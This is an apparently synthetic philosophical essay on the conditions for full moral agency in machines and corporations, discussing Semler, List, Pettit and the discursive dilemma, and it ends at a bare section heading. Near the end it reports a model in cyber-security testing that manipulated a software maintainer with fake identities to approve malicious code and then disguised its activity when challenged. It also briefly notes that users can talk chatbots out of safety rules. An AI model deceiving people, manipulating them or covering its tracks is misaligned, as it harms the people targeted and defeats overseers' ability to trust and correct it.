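# Necessary Conditions for Full Moral Agency in Artificial and Collective Agents

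## What a moral agent is and how its conditions are argued for

A moral agent is a being that can itself act rightly or wrongly and, in the full sense of the term, answer for what it does. An ordinary competent adult is the standard example. A hurricane can wreck a house and a lion can kill a gazelle, but neither has done wrong. Philosophers have argued for decades over harder cases such as children, people with psychopathy, and companies, and more recently over computers and robots. People now hand such systems decisions in medicine, law and war, so it matters in practice whether one of them could itself do wrong.

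Most accounts of what a moral agent is list conditions it must meet, and six are common. A moral agent must be open to moral evaluation, follow moral rules, have the potential to follow different ones and be moved by morality. Some philosophers add that it needs the right sort of history, and many add that it must be conscious. Whether an artificial system or an organised group could be a moral agent depends on which of these conditions are necessary and whether it could meet them.

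### Agents, patients and capacities

An agent is a being that performs actions. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, distinguishes actions from mere movements by how we explain them. John drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes that milk will quench his thirst. This is an action because the explanation cites intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires, fears and intentions. When John blinks because sand got into his eye, the explanation cites only a physical cause, so the blink is a mere movement. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, since growing leaves is not an act.

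What makes an agent a *moral* agent is less settled. On what Brey calls the standard conception, moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected to keep to moral standards, and are responsible for what they do. Someone who finds a wallet, works out that handing it in is right, and does so for that reason shows the first feature. Jen Semler counts eight meanings of "moral agent", including a being with moral obligations, a being fit for praise and blame, and a being competent in moral matters. She notes that a being could seemingly fit at least some of these meanings without fitting others. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she defines a moral agent roughly as a being that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency in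 almost the same terms.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Haksar (1998) calls such beings "recipients" in *Moral agents*, a widely cited encyclopedia entry. Kantians hold that agents and patients are the same beings, namely persons. Utilitarians owe consideration to anything with feelings, so they count many animals as patients but not agents. Haksar doubts that there could be an agent nobody can wrong, except in a weak sense of "agent" that includes robots and corporations. Semler (2025), in her Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, refuses to assume an answer. Every agent is a patient if the capacity to feel pleasure and pain is sufficient for being a patient and necessary for being an agent, but both claims need argument. That seems right, and it means that showing that a machine cannot suffer is not enough to rule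 it out as a moral agent.

A condition is *necessary* if nothing can be a full moral agent without meeting it, and *sufficient* if meeting it is enough. The capacity to act is plausibly necessary, but it is not sufficient, because a dog has it. The conditions require an agent to have certain capacities, but not to exercise them on every occasion. A sleeping judge is still a moral agent. A liar can still be one too, because ignoring a moral reason once does not show that he was unable to heed it.

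### Weak, full and Kantian senses

Haksar's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy arranges the senses of "moral agent" on a scale. At the weak end, a moral agent need only be able to conform to morality's outward demands. In this sense, we can say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries, or that a two-year-old ought not to kill, and adults may even punish the child if that does some good. The Kantian sense, at the other end, requires the ability to act for the sake of the moral law. If your family pull you out of a burning house because they are fond of you, Kantians deny that they are exercising moral agency then, though they may have exercised it earlier by cultivating their affection out of duty.

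The Kantian end of the spectrum presupposes a self that endures and can alter its own character, a will that prior causes do not determine, and an inner life in which the agent struggles against temptation. Haksar illustrates the difference with a deliberately extreme test: whether it would be fair for the wrongdoer to suffer in hell. It would be fair for Stalin, assuming he was an agent in the Kantian sense, but not for the two-year-old. The IMF, as a collective, cannot suffer at all.

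Haksar draws a less demanding account of praise and blame from David Hume. On this account, people deserve praise if they promote social welfare and blame if they cause misery, provided the conduct reflects their character and was not an accident. It does not matter how they acquired that character. Hume compared the self to a republic, but he missed a consequence that Haksar points out, which is that a group with a lasting character is then accountable in much the same way as a person.

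Full moral agency here means the status of an ordinary competent adult whom others can fairly praise and blame. It should therefore not be equated with the Kantian end of the scale, although the two may turn out to coincide. If no adult has a will free of prior causes, nobody is a Kantian agent, but Humeans would still think it fair to blame adults. Building the Kantian requirements into the definition of "full" would settle several disputed questions without argument.

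In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the computer ethicist James Moor (2007) sets out a different scale, for machines, with four kinds of ethical agent. *Ethical impact agents* merely have effects that matter morally, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have safety or security designed into them, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. *Explicit ethical agents* can process ethical information about many kinds of situation, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. *Full ethical agents* also have the metaphysical features that people usually attribute to one another, such as intentionality, consciousness and free will. Moor advised engineers to aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit agents too modest. Czyszczoń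 (2025) asks how useful the scale remains for regulation under the European Union's AI Act.

Moor's classification is an incomplete guide to moral agency. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build ethics into machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Semler goes further, arguing that the first three kinds, as Moor defines them, lack the capacity for action. She regards them as increasingly sophisticated systems rather than lesser moral agents, and argues that no amount of good behaviour will make them moral agents. Moor would presumably disagree about the explicit kind, which he describes as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. This is close to Kantian language, though he supposes that such a machine has neither consciousness nor free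 will. But he also allows that an explicit agent may only "act as if it had" general principles, in which case it is not clear that it has any.

Semler's own division is more useful for showing that "full" adds accountability. A *deontic* moral agent is one whose acts can be right, wrong, required or permitted. A *responsible* moral agent is one whom others can also hold to account, which she calls fully-fledged moral agency. On her view, a schoolchild who punches a classmate does wrong but is not yet accountable in the way an adult would be. The question is then what a being needs in order to be accountable.

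### Two rival lists

Tolmeijer and colleagues report that, for Himma, a moral agent must (1) be an agent, (2) be able to choose freely, (3) be able to deliberate about how it ought to act, and (4) understand moral rules well enough to apply them correctly in paradigm cases. Himma says that free choice requires at least that the being is the direct cause of its own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B helplessly angry, B has not freely chosen what B then does. To meet the fourth condition, the being needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and a grasp of basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also recognise which facts make a rule relevant, such as a loaded gun at someone's head, and judge clear cases correctly, for instance that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

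Semler also lists four conditions. *Action* means intentional action, which arises from beliefs, desires and intentions. *Moral concepts* requires the ability to grasp and apply terms like "wrong", but not a complete or correct moral theory. *Responsiveness to moral reasons* requires an agent to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an act, and be able to change course accordingly. Suppose Aleks can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a slow way that will injure nobody. He meets the first requirement if he recognizes the injury as morally important, the second if he counts it against the quick route, and the third if he can take the slow route because of it. *Moral understanding* is a grasp of why an act is wrong. It includes the ability to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words and apply it to a similar case.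 Someone who looked up every answer in a moral rulebook might respond to the right reasons without understanding them.

The table sets the two lists against the six candidates.

| Candidate condition | Himma | Semler |
|---|---|---|
| Being open to moral evaluation | Agency | Action, moral concepts |
| Following moral rules | Deliberation, correct use of rules in paradigm cases | Moral concepts, moral understanding |
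| Potential to follow different rules | Free choice (in part) | Responsiveness to moral reasons (in part) |
| Being moved by morality | No separate entry | No separate entry; responsiveness covers some of it |
| Suitable history | No entry | No entry |
| Consciousness | Not on the list, but the other entries presuppose it | Not necessary |

The match is loose in places, especially in the third row. Himma's free choice concerns where an act comes from, while Semler's responsiveness concerns what the agent would have done if the reasons had been different. Neither is quite the ability to live by different rules, since a being could respond to every change of circumstance while always applying one fixed rule. Himma also requires the capacity for deliberation, whereas Semler thinks an agent can respond to moral reasons without actively thinking them over, as people often do when they grab a child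 who is about to step into the road. Perhaps more surprisingly, neither philosopher lists motivation as a separate condition. Semler treats it as an objection, and replies that a being that believes helping is right and wants to do what is right already has a motive.

### How to show that a condition is necessary

Let C be any candidate. To call C necessary is to claim that no full moral agent lacks C, so a single full moral agent without C refutes the claim. The usual method follows from this: find or imagine a being that lacks only C, and ask whether it is still a moral agent. Semler's article is a long application of the method. She imagines a team that builds a robot with all four capacities on her list and cannot give it consciousness, and she asks at each step whether the robot is missing anything that moral agency needs. (Her answer is no, and many philosophers disagree.)

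If a being that lacks condition C is still a moral agent, C is not necessary. If the being is not a moral agent, that gives C some support but does not prove it necessary, because something else might do C's job in a differently built being. For example, people often notice suffering by feeling along with the sufferer, and a person who lost that capacity might start to overlook suffering, but a being that learned about suffering from testimony or inferred it from bodily signs might not. Anyone who defends a condition as necessary therefore needs to explain why nothing else could do its job.

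Real cases rarely differ in only one respect. Some philosophers have argued from psychopathy that sharing other people's feelings is necessary for moral agency, since psychopaths can tell what others feel but do not share those feelings. As Semler replies, psychopaths also have a range of deficits in governing their own conduct, which may be why they fall short of moral agency. Alternatively, they may be moral agents who behave badly. Imaginary cases can isolate a single factor perfectly, but nobody has ever met the beings they describe, and Semler concedes that her claim about moral understanding without consciousness is to some extent speculative. Some conditions cannot be isolated even in imagination. For example, a being that cannot act also cannot act for moral reasons. The argument that such a condition is necessary has to rest on this dependence.

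Conditions for moral agency can also be argued for from intuitive verdicts about cases. In her thesis, Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and deals with people but whose inner workings are a mystery. She suggests that intuitions about whether TJ is a moral agent might reasonably fail. Those intuitions come from experience with adult humans, in whom many capacities occur together. People can easily move from "this is part of what makes humans moral agents" to "nothing could be a moral agent without it", which mistakes a sufficient feature for a necessary one. A verdict about an unfamiliar being is therefore weak evidence until someone can give a reason for it.

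### Five cases

Semler gives the example of a toddler who shares his toys so that the other children will keep playing with him, and who would refuse to share if that got him more playtime. She concludes that he acts, and even follows a moral norm, but does neither right nor wrong because he has no moral concepts. The earlier example of the punch in the playground suggests that this isn't true of older children.

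The psychopath in the philosophical literature knows which acts count as wrong and can say so, but does not treat their wrongness as a reason against doing them. Semler thinks such a person acts wrongly without being fully responsible. This description of psychopaths is partly stipulated, so arguments based on it may not apply to actual people with the diagnosis. There are few studies of psychopaths' moral reasoning, the findings often conflict, and it is unclear whether the subjects believe the moral judgments they report.

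A hypothetical care robot in a nursing home reminds residents to take their medicine, helps them out of bed and calls a nurse when somebody falls. Its designers gave it a rule never to force medicine on a resident who refuses. Although the rule comes from the designers in either case, the robot is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms if the rule works as a fixed reflex, and closer to an explicit one if the robot can weigh a refusal against the danger to the resident.

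A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce fitting continuations, and has access to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps. One that handles refund requests for a shop might turn down a dishonest claim and explain, in fluent moral language, why paying would be unfair to other customers, which the toddler could not have done. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such systems are still not moral agents, because their outputs are neither commitments that the system owns nor responses to reasons, and drawing outputs partly at random is not choosing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cautions that people who rate a model's moral judgments highly are rating its outputs, and that their ratings do not establish that the model understands anything.

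The last case is a company whose board votes to keep selling a dangerous heater after reading its engineers' warnings. The company has procedures for forming judgments and carrying them out, and these may outlast every current director. It has no inner life apart from that of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit are among those who hold that such groups can still be moral agents, and Semler remarks that if companies fail to qualify, it will not be for lack of consciousness. Unlike the robot and the program, a company has conscious members, so it is a poor test of whether moral agency can exist without consciousness anywhere in the agent.

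### Whether the search for conditions is worth making

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that philosophers should stop searching for the conditions of moral agency, at least for machines. One side of the debate requires rationality, free will and consciousness. The other, following Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, requires only that a system interact with its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting and adapt how it does so, which many computer programs can do. Behdadi and Munthe doubt that the two sides are discussing the same concept. They also think the debate is useless in practice. If a machine showed all the outward signs that lead people to treat one another as moral agents, they think there would be a good case for treating it *as if* it were one, whatever the metaphysics, and they would rather include too many beings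 than too few. They propose asking instead how far artificial entities should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible.

The charge of confusion is fair, and the remedy is to use one meaning consistently. The proposed replacement is less convincing, because practices of blame already depend on an answer to the question of what moral agency requires. People excuse the toddler because of what he cannot yet understand. Semler describes someone who warms to a voice on the telephone, learns that it is an automated response and withdraws the standing she had given it. Her relationship with the voice rested on a false belief about what it could do. Deciding on principle who should take part in blame means saying which capacities blame requires, so anyone who adopts the replacement still has to identify conditions for moral agency.

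Behdadi and Munthe could answer that we should include a machine in the practice if blaming it does some good. But they themselves ask whether this would also license holding infants responsible when that served a social purpose. They also acknowledge what they call a demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who belong, and one loose enough to include all those humans may admit machines that do not belong. Nobody can recognise either result as a mistake without some prior idea of who belongs. Their preference for including doubtful cases also creates a risk that, if the nursing home blames the robot for a resident's injury, the people who designed and deployed it will escape blame they deserve.

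## Whether companies and machines act at all

The heater company and the refund program can do wrong only if they can act. Himma and Semler both require a moral agent to be capable of action. If companies and machines are not, there is little point in asking whether they follow moral rules or care about them. Everyday speech does not settle whether they can act, because people say that a company sued, a program decided, the market panicked and the car refused to start, but do not mean all of these equally literally.

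### What makes an event an action

Most philosophers who write about action start from a causal theory whose standard form comes from Donald Davidson. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the modern debate to Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1957 that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, with the agent's reasons as the answer. Davidson took a reason to be a pair of states: a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards some outcome, and a belief that the act will help bring it about. He held that the pair both makes sense of the act and causes it. Suppose a director wants to protect customers and believes that a recall would protect them, but votes for the recall only because a competitor has bribed her. She has a good reason to vote for the recall, but it is not her reason for doing so,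 because it did not cause her vote.

The states also have to cause the act in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and realises he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, yet he did not drop the man on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases.

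List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses a test that partly solves this problem. An intention is the *difference-making cause* of an act if (1) the agent would not have performed the act without the intention, and (2) the agent would also have performed it, given the intention, in other similar circumstances. When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, her intention meets both conditions. The exact pattern of firing in her neurons fails (1), because she would still have raised her arm if a slightly different pattern had carried the same intention. The climber's wish plausibly fails (2), because on a calmer day he could have had the same wish without loosening his grip. The test does not depend on what the agent is made of, so we can apply it to companies and machines.

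In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. These requirements are modest. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit imagines a six-inch-high robot that rolls around a table top and sets fallen bottles upright. It fails when the lights are off, when somebody plants a photograph of a bottle, or when a bottle lies so near the edge that the robot knocks it to the floor. But in normal conditions it reliably detects fallen bottles and rights them, and for Pettit that is enough to make it an agent, as a cat or a dog is.

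Some computer scientists ask for even less. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently, and they count a thermostat as one, provided we include the process that created it. Semler does not object to the definition, but denies that it picks out the kind of agency that moral agency needs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, set no single threshold and instead describe agents by how far they have each of seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected value to possible behaviours, choosing among them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room both score low. This is a sensible way to describe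 the variety, but a system's scores on all seven can still leave open whether it could do wrong. For that, Semler requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

### Two tests for beliefs and desires

We can't observe beliefs directly, so we need some test for whether a being has them. Interpretivists hold that a being has intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, if ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's, which distinguishes three stances. We take the *physical stance* when we explain a volcano by geological forces. We take the *design stance* when we ignore an alarm clock's wiring and predict that it will ring at seven because that is what alarm clocks are for. We take the *intentional stance* when we ascribe beliefs and desires to a being and predict that it will act in line with them. For example, if we know that Jamie intends to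 make guacamole, we can predict where in the shop she will go. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this last way.

Semler holds a moderate view, on which the intentional stance must be explanatorily *useful* for something to have mental states. Borrowing from Lederman and Mahowald, she takes this to mean that the stance gives a sufficiently simpler explanation, with accurate predictions across a wide range of hypothetical circumstances. She rejects the weaker view that being able to take the stance is enough, because we would then have to say that volcanoes want to spew lava. She also rejects the stronger view that the stance must be necessary for explanation, because in principle we might explain even a person by her neurons and upbringing. This stronger view would also give a machine a better claim to mental states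 the harder it was for anyone to understand.

For representationalists, a belief is an internal state that stands for something in the world. To decide whether a state qualifies, Semler considers whether it is suitably connected to what it represents, whether it combines with other states in patterns that resemble ordinary reasoning, and whether the system has the concepts involved. Two chess programs might make exactly the same moves even though one uses an internal model of the board and the other looks up each move in an impossibly large table. A representationalist could credit only the first with beliefs about the position, while an interpretivist who looked only at the moves would have to treat them alike.

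Dennett's definition makes agency seem to depend on the observer. List keeps the intentional stance but treats its success as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't suppose that gravity *is* the success of the explanation. List's amendment changes what can count against a verdict about whether something is an agent.

 

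Dennett defines having beliefs as being predictable from the intentional stance, so if we can predict a system well that way, nothing we find inside it could show that it lacks beliefs. List allows that we could discover this if examining the system's internal workings gave us a better explanation. On his view, a system's behaviour gives us a reason to expect suitable internal states, and examining its workings can confirm or overturn that expectation.

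### How a company could make a decision

Peter French gave the classic account of corporate action in 1979. As Fourie summarises it, a company has an *internal decision structure*, made up of an organisational flow chart and rules for making corporate decisions. This structure subordinates and combines individuals' intentions and acts into a company decision. For example, one director of the heater company might vote to keep selling because she fears for her bonus, another because he distrusts the engineers, and a third because he wants the meeting to end. Under the company's rules, their three votes pass a resolution, and French would say that we can redescribe the same event as the company deciding to keep selling. The company's reason might be the sales forecast in the board papers, even if none of the three directors cared about it.

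List argues that we have a provisional justification for thinking that some organised groups really are agents. We cannot explain what these groups do without ascribing agency to them, and when a property is indispensable for explaining something's behaviour, we are provisionally justified in thinking that the thing has it. Economists model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The argument does not apply to most collections of people. Ascribing aims to the pedestrians on a street explains nothing, and workers on strike act together without forming an additional agent.

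A company has a decision-making structure that a market lacks. This structure lets us predict how the company's judgments would change with new evidence and what it would then do. A common argument against corporate agency is that a company is only a web of contracts, like a market, and that markets "think" banking stocks are overvalued only in a manner of speaking. Pettit answers that one might as well argue that animals are not agents because animals and trees both consist of cells and trees are not agents.

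### The discursive dilemma

A company's judgments cannot be reduced to those of its members by taking "the company believes" to mean "most of the directors believe". Suppose three directors of the heater company agree that they must act if and only if the risk is serious and a remedy is feasible. They vote as follows.

| | The risk is serious | A remedy is feasible | We must act if and only if both hold | We must act |
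|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority position is inconsistent because the board accepts that the risk is serious, that a remedy is feasible and that it must act if both are true, yet denies that it must act. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where two of three judges can find that there was a valid contract and two can find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one thinks the defendant liable.

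The board can repair the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and accepting what follows. It then judges that it must act, although two of its three directors think otherwise. Alternatively, it can keep the majority's verdict on the conclusion and reject a premise, for example by denying that a remedy is feasible. But two directors think a remedy is feasible, so the company again holds a judgment that most of its directors reject. Because the majority verdicts contradict one another, any consistent set of verdicts on all four questions must depart from the majority on at least one.

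A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise wins by two votes to one, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the group follows its votes on the premises, it will buy the device anyway. The votes can also take place at different meetings. A political party may promise lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, and find in September that it has to cut other spending or revise one of its promises.

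List and Pettit proved that, under fairly undemanding conditions, no voting rule can avoid the problem. Suppose a group of at least two people judges at least two independent propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are *complete* (for each proposition on the list, they accept either it or its negation), *consistent*, and *deductively closed* (they accept anything on the list that follows from what they accept). If a rule gives everyone equal weight and settles every proposition in the same way, purely by the members' judgments on that proposition, it cannot turn every possible combination of such judgments into group judgments with the same three properties.

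The board's votes show why, if "we must act" is taken to mean that both premises are true. Two directors accept that the risk is serious, two that a remedy is feasible, and two that the company need not act. A rule of the kind described must give these three propositions the same verdict, because each has two supporters. If the board accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "we must act", which implies that the risk is serious, a proposition it has rejected.

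Real groups avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can give the premises priority, or they can let one person decide, in which case the group's judgments are just that person's. Pettit suggests a *straw-vote* procedure, in which members check each result against what the group has already accepted and decide together what to revise. He thinks a group that finds and corrects contradictions in its own record this way is making up its own mind. In his view, this refutes Thomas Hobbes's claim that a corporate body always takes its mind from a ruler or from the mechanical result of a majority vote.

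This seems right as an objection to simply equating a company's view with the majority's, but it does not show that anything exists beyond the three directors and their procedure. Anyone who knew all their votes and the rule they used could work out the company's judgment.

### The individualist objection

Individualists hold that only human beings act. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that respect for the dignity of individuals requires us to recognise that they alone act and answer for their actions, and that talk of collective agency is at best shorthand for a sum of individual acts. The discursive dilemma shows that a simple sum is not enough, because adding up what the directors believe about acting gives the wrong answer. But Lewis could use a longer paraphrase that also mentions the procedure. This is easy for three directors but impractical for a firm with thousands of employees, which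 is why Semler thinks it is useful to ascribe beliefs and desires to companies even if it is not necessary. Usefulness is enough for a defender of the moderate test. List's argument for group agency requires such ascriptions to be indispensable, and an individualist may reply that the longer paraphrase still explains the firm's behaviour, however cumbersome it is.

Velasquez (2003) argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* that a core argument for corporate agency rests on the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A heap of sand can be heavy though no grain is, and nobody concludes that the heap is something separate from the grains. Likewise, if a company has a judgment that its members lack, that does not by itself make it a separate agent. The best reply is that companies, unlike heaps, revise their judgments when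 evidence comes in and act on the result.

Fourie reports a deeper objection from Velasquez. Individual people have *intrinsic* intentionality, because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. Groups have only *as-if* intentionality, meaning that we describe them by analogy with people, or a legal system declares that it will treat them as if they had purposes. Pettit would answer that a company fits the functional profile of an agent and that nothing else matters. Studying companies more closely cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether a state must belong to a conscious mind to be a real belief. Anyone who thinks it must will have to exclude non-conscious machines for the same reason.

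The remaining objection is that corporate acts come from people, since a company can do nothing unless some person does something. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, compare a company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he cannot help committing a crime. Even if the company has beliefs and intentions, its members put them there and it cannot refuse them. They also argue that intending an event does not make it one's own act, because if I plan to rob a shop but somebody else robs it first, I am not the robber.

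The point about the robbery is a good one, and defenders of corporate agency need to supply the missing link. The difference-making test offers a way to do this. If the heaters would not have stayed on sale without the board's resolution, and the same resolution would have kept them on sale with different managers and sales staff, then the resolution is a difference-making cause of the sales, and no particular employee's intention has to be one. The would-be robber's plan fails this test because the shop would have lost its money anyway.

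The comparison with the neuroscientist is less persuasive. He stands outside his victim and controls him at will, whereas directors work under rules that constrain them too. Director B, who thinks that no remedy is feasible, may have to carry out a recall because the board's premises require it. Bhargava and Velasquez say that if every member of a racist group gave up racism, the group would change too, since the members would begin to remove its racist policies. But until they had removed them, the group could still turn people away under a lending rule that no member believed in. The objection does have some force against a company with one dominant owner, because the company's decisions may be no more than the owner's.

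### Semler's case against machines

This last objection does not apply to machines. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that an AI system does not act through human members, and that if its racist programmer reforms, the program does not change. The difficulty is that machines may not have any intentional states to act on.

In "Artificial 'Agents' are Not Agents", a chapter of her January 2025 thesis, Semler argues that existing artificial systems have no agency on either test. Her evidence about language models comes mostly from ChatGPT, GPT-3 and GPT-4. She also discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Her main example is AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

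She first responds to a moderate form of interpretivism. When ChatGPT makes up a fact, we learn little by supposing that it has a false belief or wants to deceive us. We learn more from its training data, its method of generating text and the prompt. Its apparent beliefs are also unstable, since small changes of wording can produce very different answers and users can talk it out of its safety rules. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot keeps open a range of objects that fit its answers so far. If the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object. They describe the chatbot as a simulator that maintains many possible characters at once. An actress also says inconsistent things in different films, but we have independent evidence of her own beliefs, such as interviews.

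Semler also cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues, who used the fact that language models are trained to predict the next word to work out in advance where they would fail. The models decoded simple ciphers better when the hidden message was a common phrase, and they sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse alphabetical order. She takes this to favour the design stance. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also find the alphabet harder backwards, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about it.

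Dennett's case is stronger for AlphaZero. He thought that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Semler replies that we can instead say it avoids moves that earned low rewards in training. If a rule of chess changed, AlphaZero would keep breaking the new rule however often it lost, whereas a human player would learn. This shows that its "knowledge" is rigid. But Semler also claims that the design stance leaves out nothing about AlphaZero's play. That comes close to requiring that the intentional stance be necessary, a requirement she had rejected as too strict. An opponent who knows how AlphaZero learned can predict very little about its next move, while one who assumes that it wants to win can at least rule out the bad moves.

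Butlin proposes a way to attribute action to a system without attributing beliefs or desires to it. On his view, a system has minimal agency if it learns to select outputs for what they contribute to its performance over a whole episode, and it acts for reasons if it can also look several steps ahead and choose accordingly. Semler is willing to grant this for the sake of argument, but denies that the reasons would be moral ones.

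The first difficulty on the representationalist test is explaining how a system trained on text could represent anything but text. Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders and learns the statistics of their messages. It can impersonate one of them in small talk, but when the other asks how to make a weapon from nearby materials, it can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the words with sticks or mud. David Chalmers replies that a being without senses could still think about the world through language, since other speakers connect its words to things. Semler accepts that such a being is possible but denies that we can infer anything about a next-word predictor from this.

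Semler then asks whether the models reason in recognisably human patterns. Musker and Pavlick told GPT-4 stories in which they varied an object's design, structure or use. These changes affected whether it called the object a mop, for example, much as they affected people's answers, whereas GPT-3 had done badly. The study covered only mops, pencils and whistles. Li and colleagues found signs that a small model trained on Othello games represented the board internally, while Vafa and colleagues found that models did poorly on tests that a system with a coherent model of its domain should pass. Other researchers found that a model that had learned "A is B" often could not supply "B is A". Semler concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who ascribe mental states to these systems, and that they have not met it.

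### List's contrary case and newer systems

List thinks we already have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, though he does not try to settle which ones have everything that free will requires. He relies partly on Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that a language model might well have beliefs because beliefs would help it predict text. An accurate map of the world helps people get from Prague to Toronto, and it might also help a system that has to continue what such people write. Semler had earlier found this kind of argument unconvincing. A separate tube for food would be the best way to prevent choking, but humans never evolved one. Similarly, if a model can predict well enough with shortcuts and memory, we should expect it to use those instead of forming beliefs.

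This is their central disagreement, and List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, treats it as largely empirical. He cites 2023 experiments in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models had internal representations of space and time that stayed stable when the prompt changed, including individual neurons that tracked coordinates. This partly answers the complaint about instability, since a model's representations can be more stable than its answers. But these findings are no more recent than much of Semler's evidence, so List and Semler are judging the same generation of models differently. And a representation of where Paris is counts as a belief only if the system also uses it to decide what to do.

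List also answers those who say that a machine is "just" running an algorithm. A person is just neurons at one level of description, and we still explain her vote by her intentions. The test for a machine is whether its behaviour varies systematically with its goals and representations or only with details of the computation. Semler worries that the better we understand a system, the less we gain from ascribing mental states to it. List concludes almost the opposite, that engineers who want to explain a system's behaviour have a reason to build one with stable goals and beliefs that people can cite in their explanations.

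Language-model agents, such as those that handle refunds, are a harder case for Semler than ChatGPT was. She left open whether they act, noting evidence from 2023 that models struggled to use tools correctly. She suggested that a real artificial agent would need a connection to the world beyond language, the ability to keep learning after deployment, and probably a new architecture. Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 version of their paper, describe agents that act on the world and form, simulate and evaluate plans and sub-goals. People still supply most of these agents' final goals, and the agents' reasoning about hypothetical situations remains fairly shallow. But an employee running an errand is also pursuing a goal that someone else set, and the employee still acts.

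Fourie discusses a more dramatic case, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026. During cyber-security testing, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, which nobody programmed but which help a system to reach the goal it has. Saying that the model "researched" and "tried" already assumes the intentional stance, so the report is not proof that the stance is correct. But the stance explains why these steps belong together and why the cover-up came after the challenge. Saying that the model predicted the next word explains neither, although it is true of every step. Semler could say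 that the model was playing the part of a hacker, but it is hard to distinguish an aim from a part that a system keeps up through a whole operation and adapts to each obstacle.

Barandiaran and Almendros, however, concluded in 2025 that language models are not agents. Their standard, which Fourie traces to the study of living things, requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms that arise from its own conditions of survival, and actively regulate its dealings with the world. A language model fails this standard because it has nothing to keep alive. But Pettit's bottle robot fails for the same reason, and it is not obvious why something must be trying to survive to act on purpose.

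For moral agency, it is more useful to ask how stable a particular system's states are. Suppose the refund agent rejects a claim, apparently because it believes the receipt is forged. Ascribing that belief to it explains little if it would have paid had the customer written more politely. The belief explains a good deal if the agent would have rejected the claim however it was worded, would have paid had the receipt been genuine, and goes on to flag the customer's other purchases. On the moderate test that Semler adopts, such a system could fairly be said to have refused the refund, whether or not ChatGPT was acting in 2023. A representationalist would still want to know what inside the system had tracked the forgery.

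## Being open to moral evaluation

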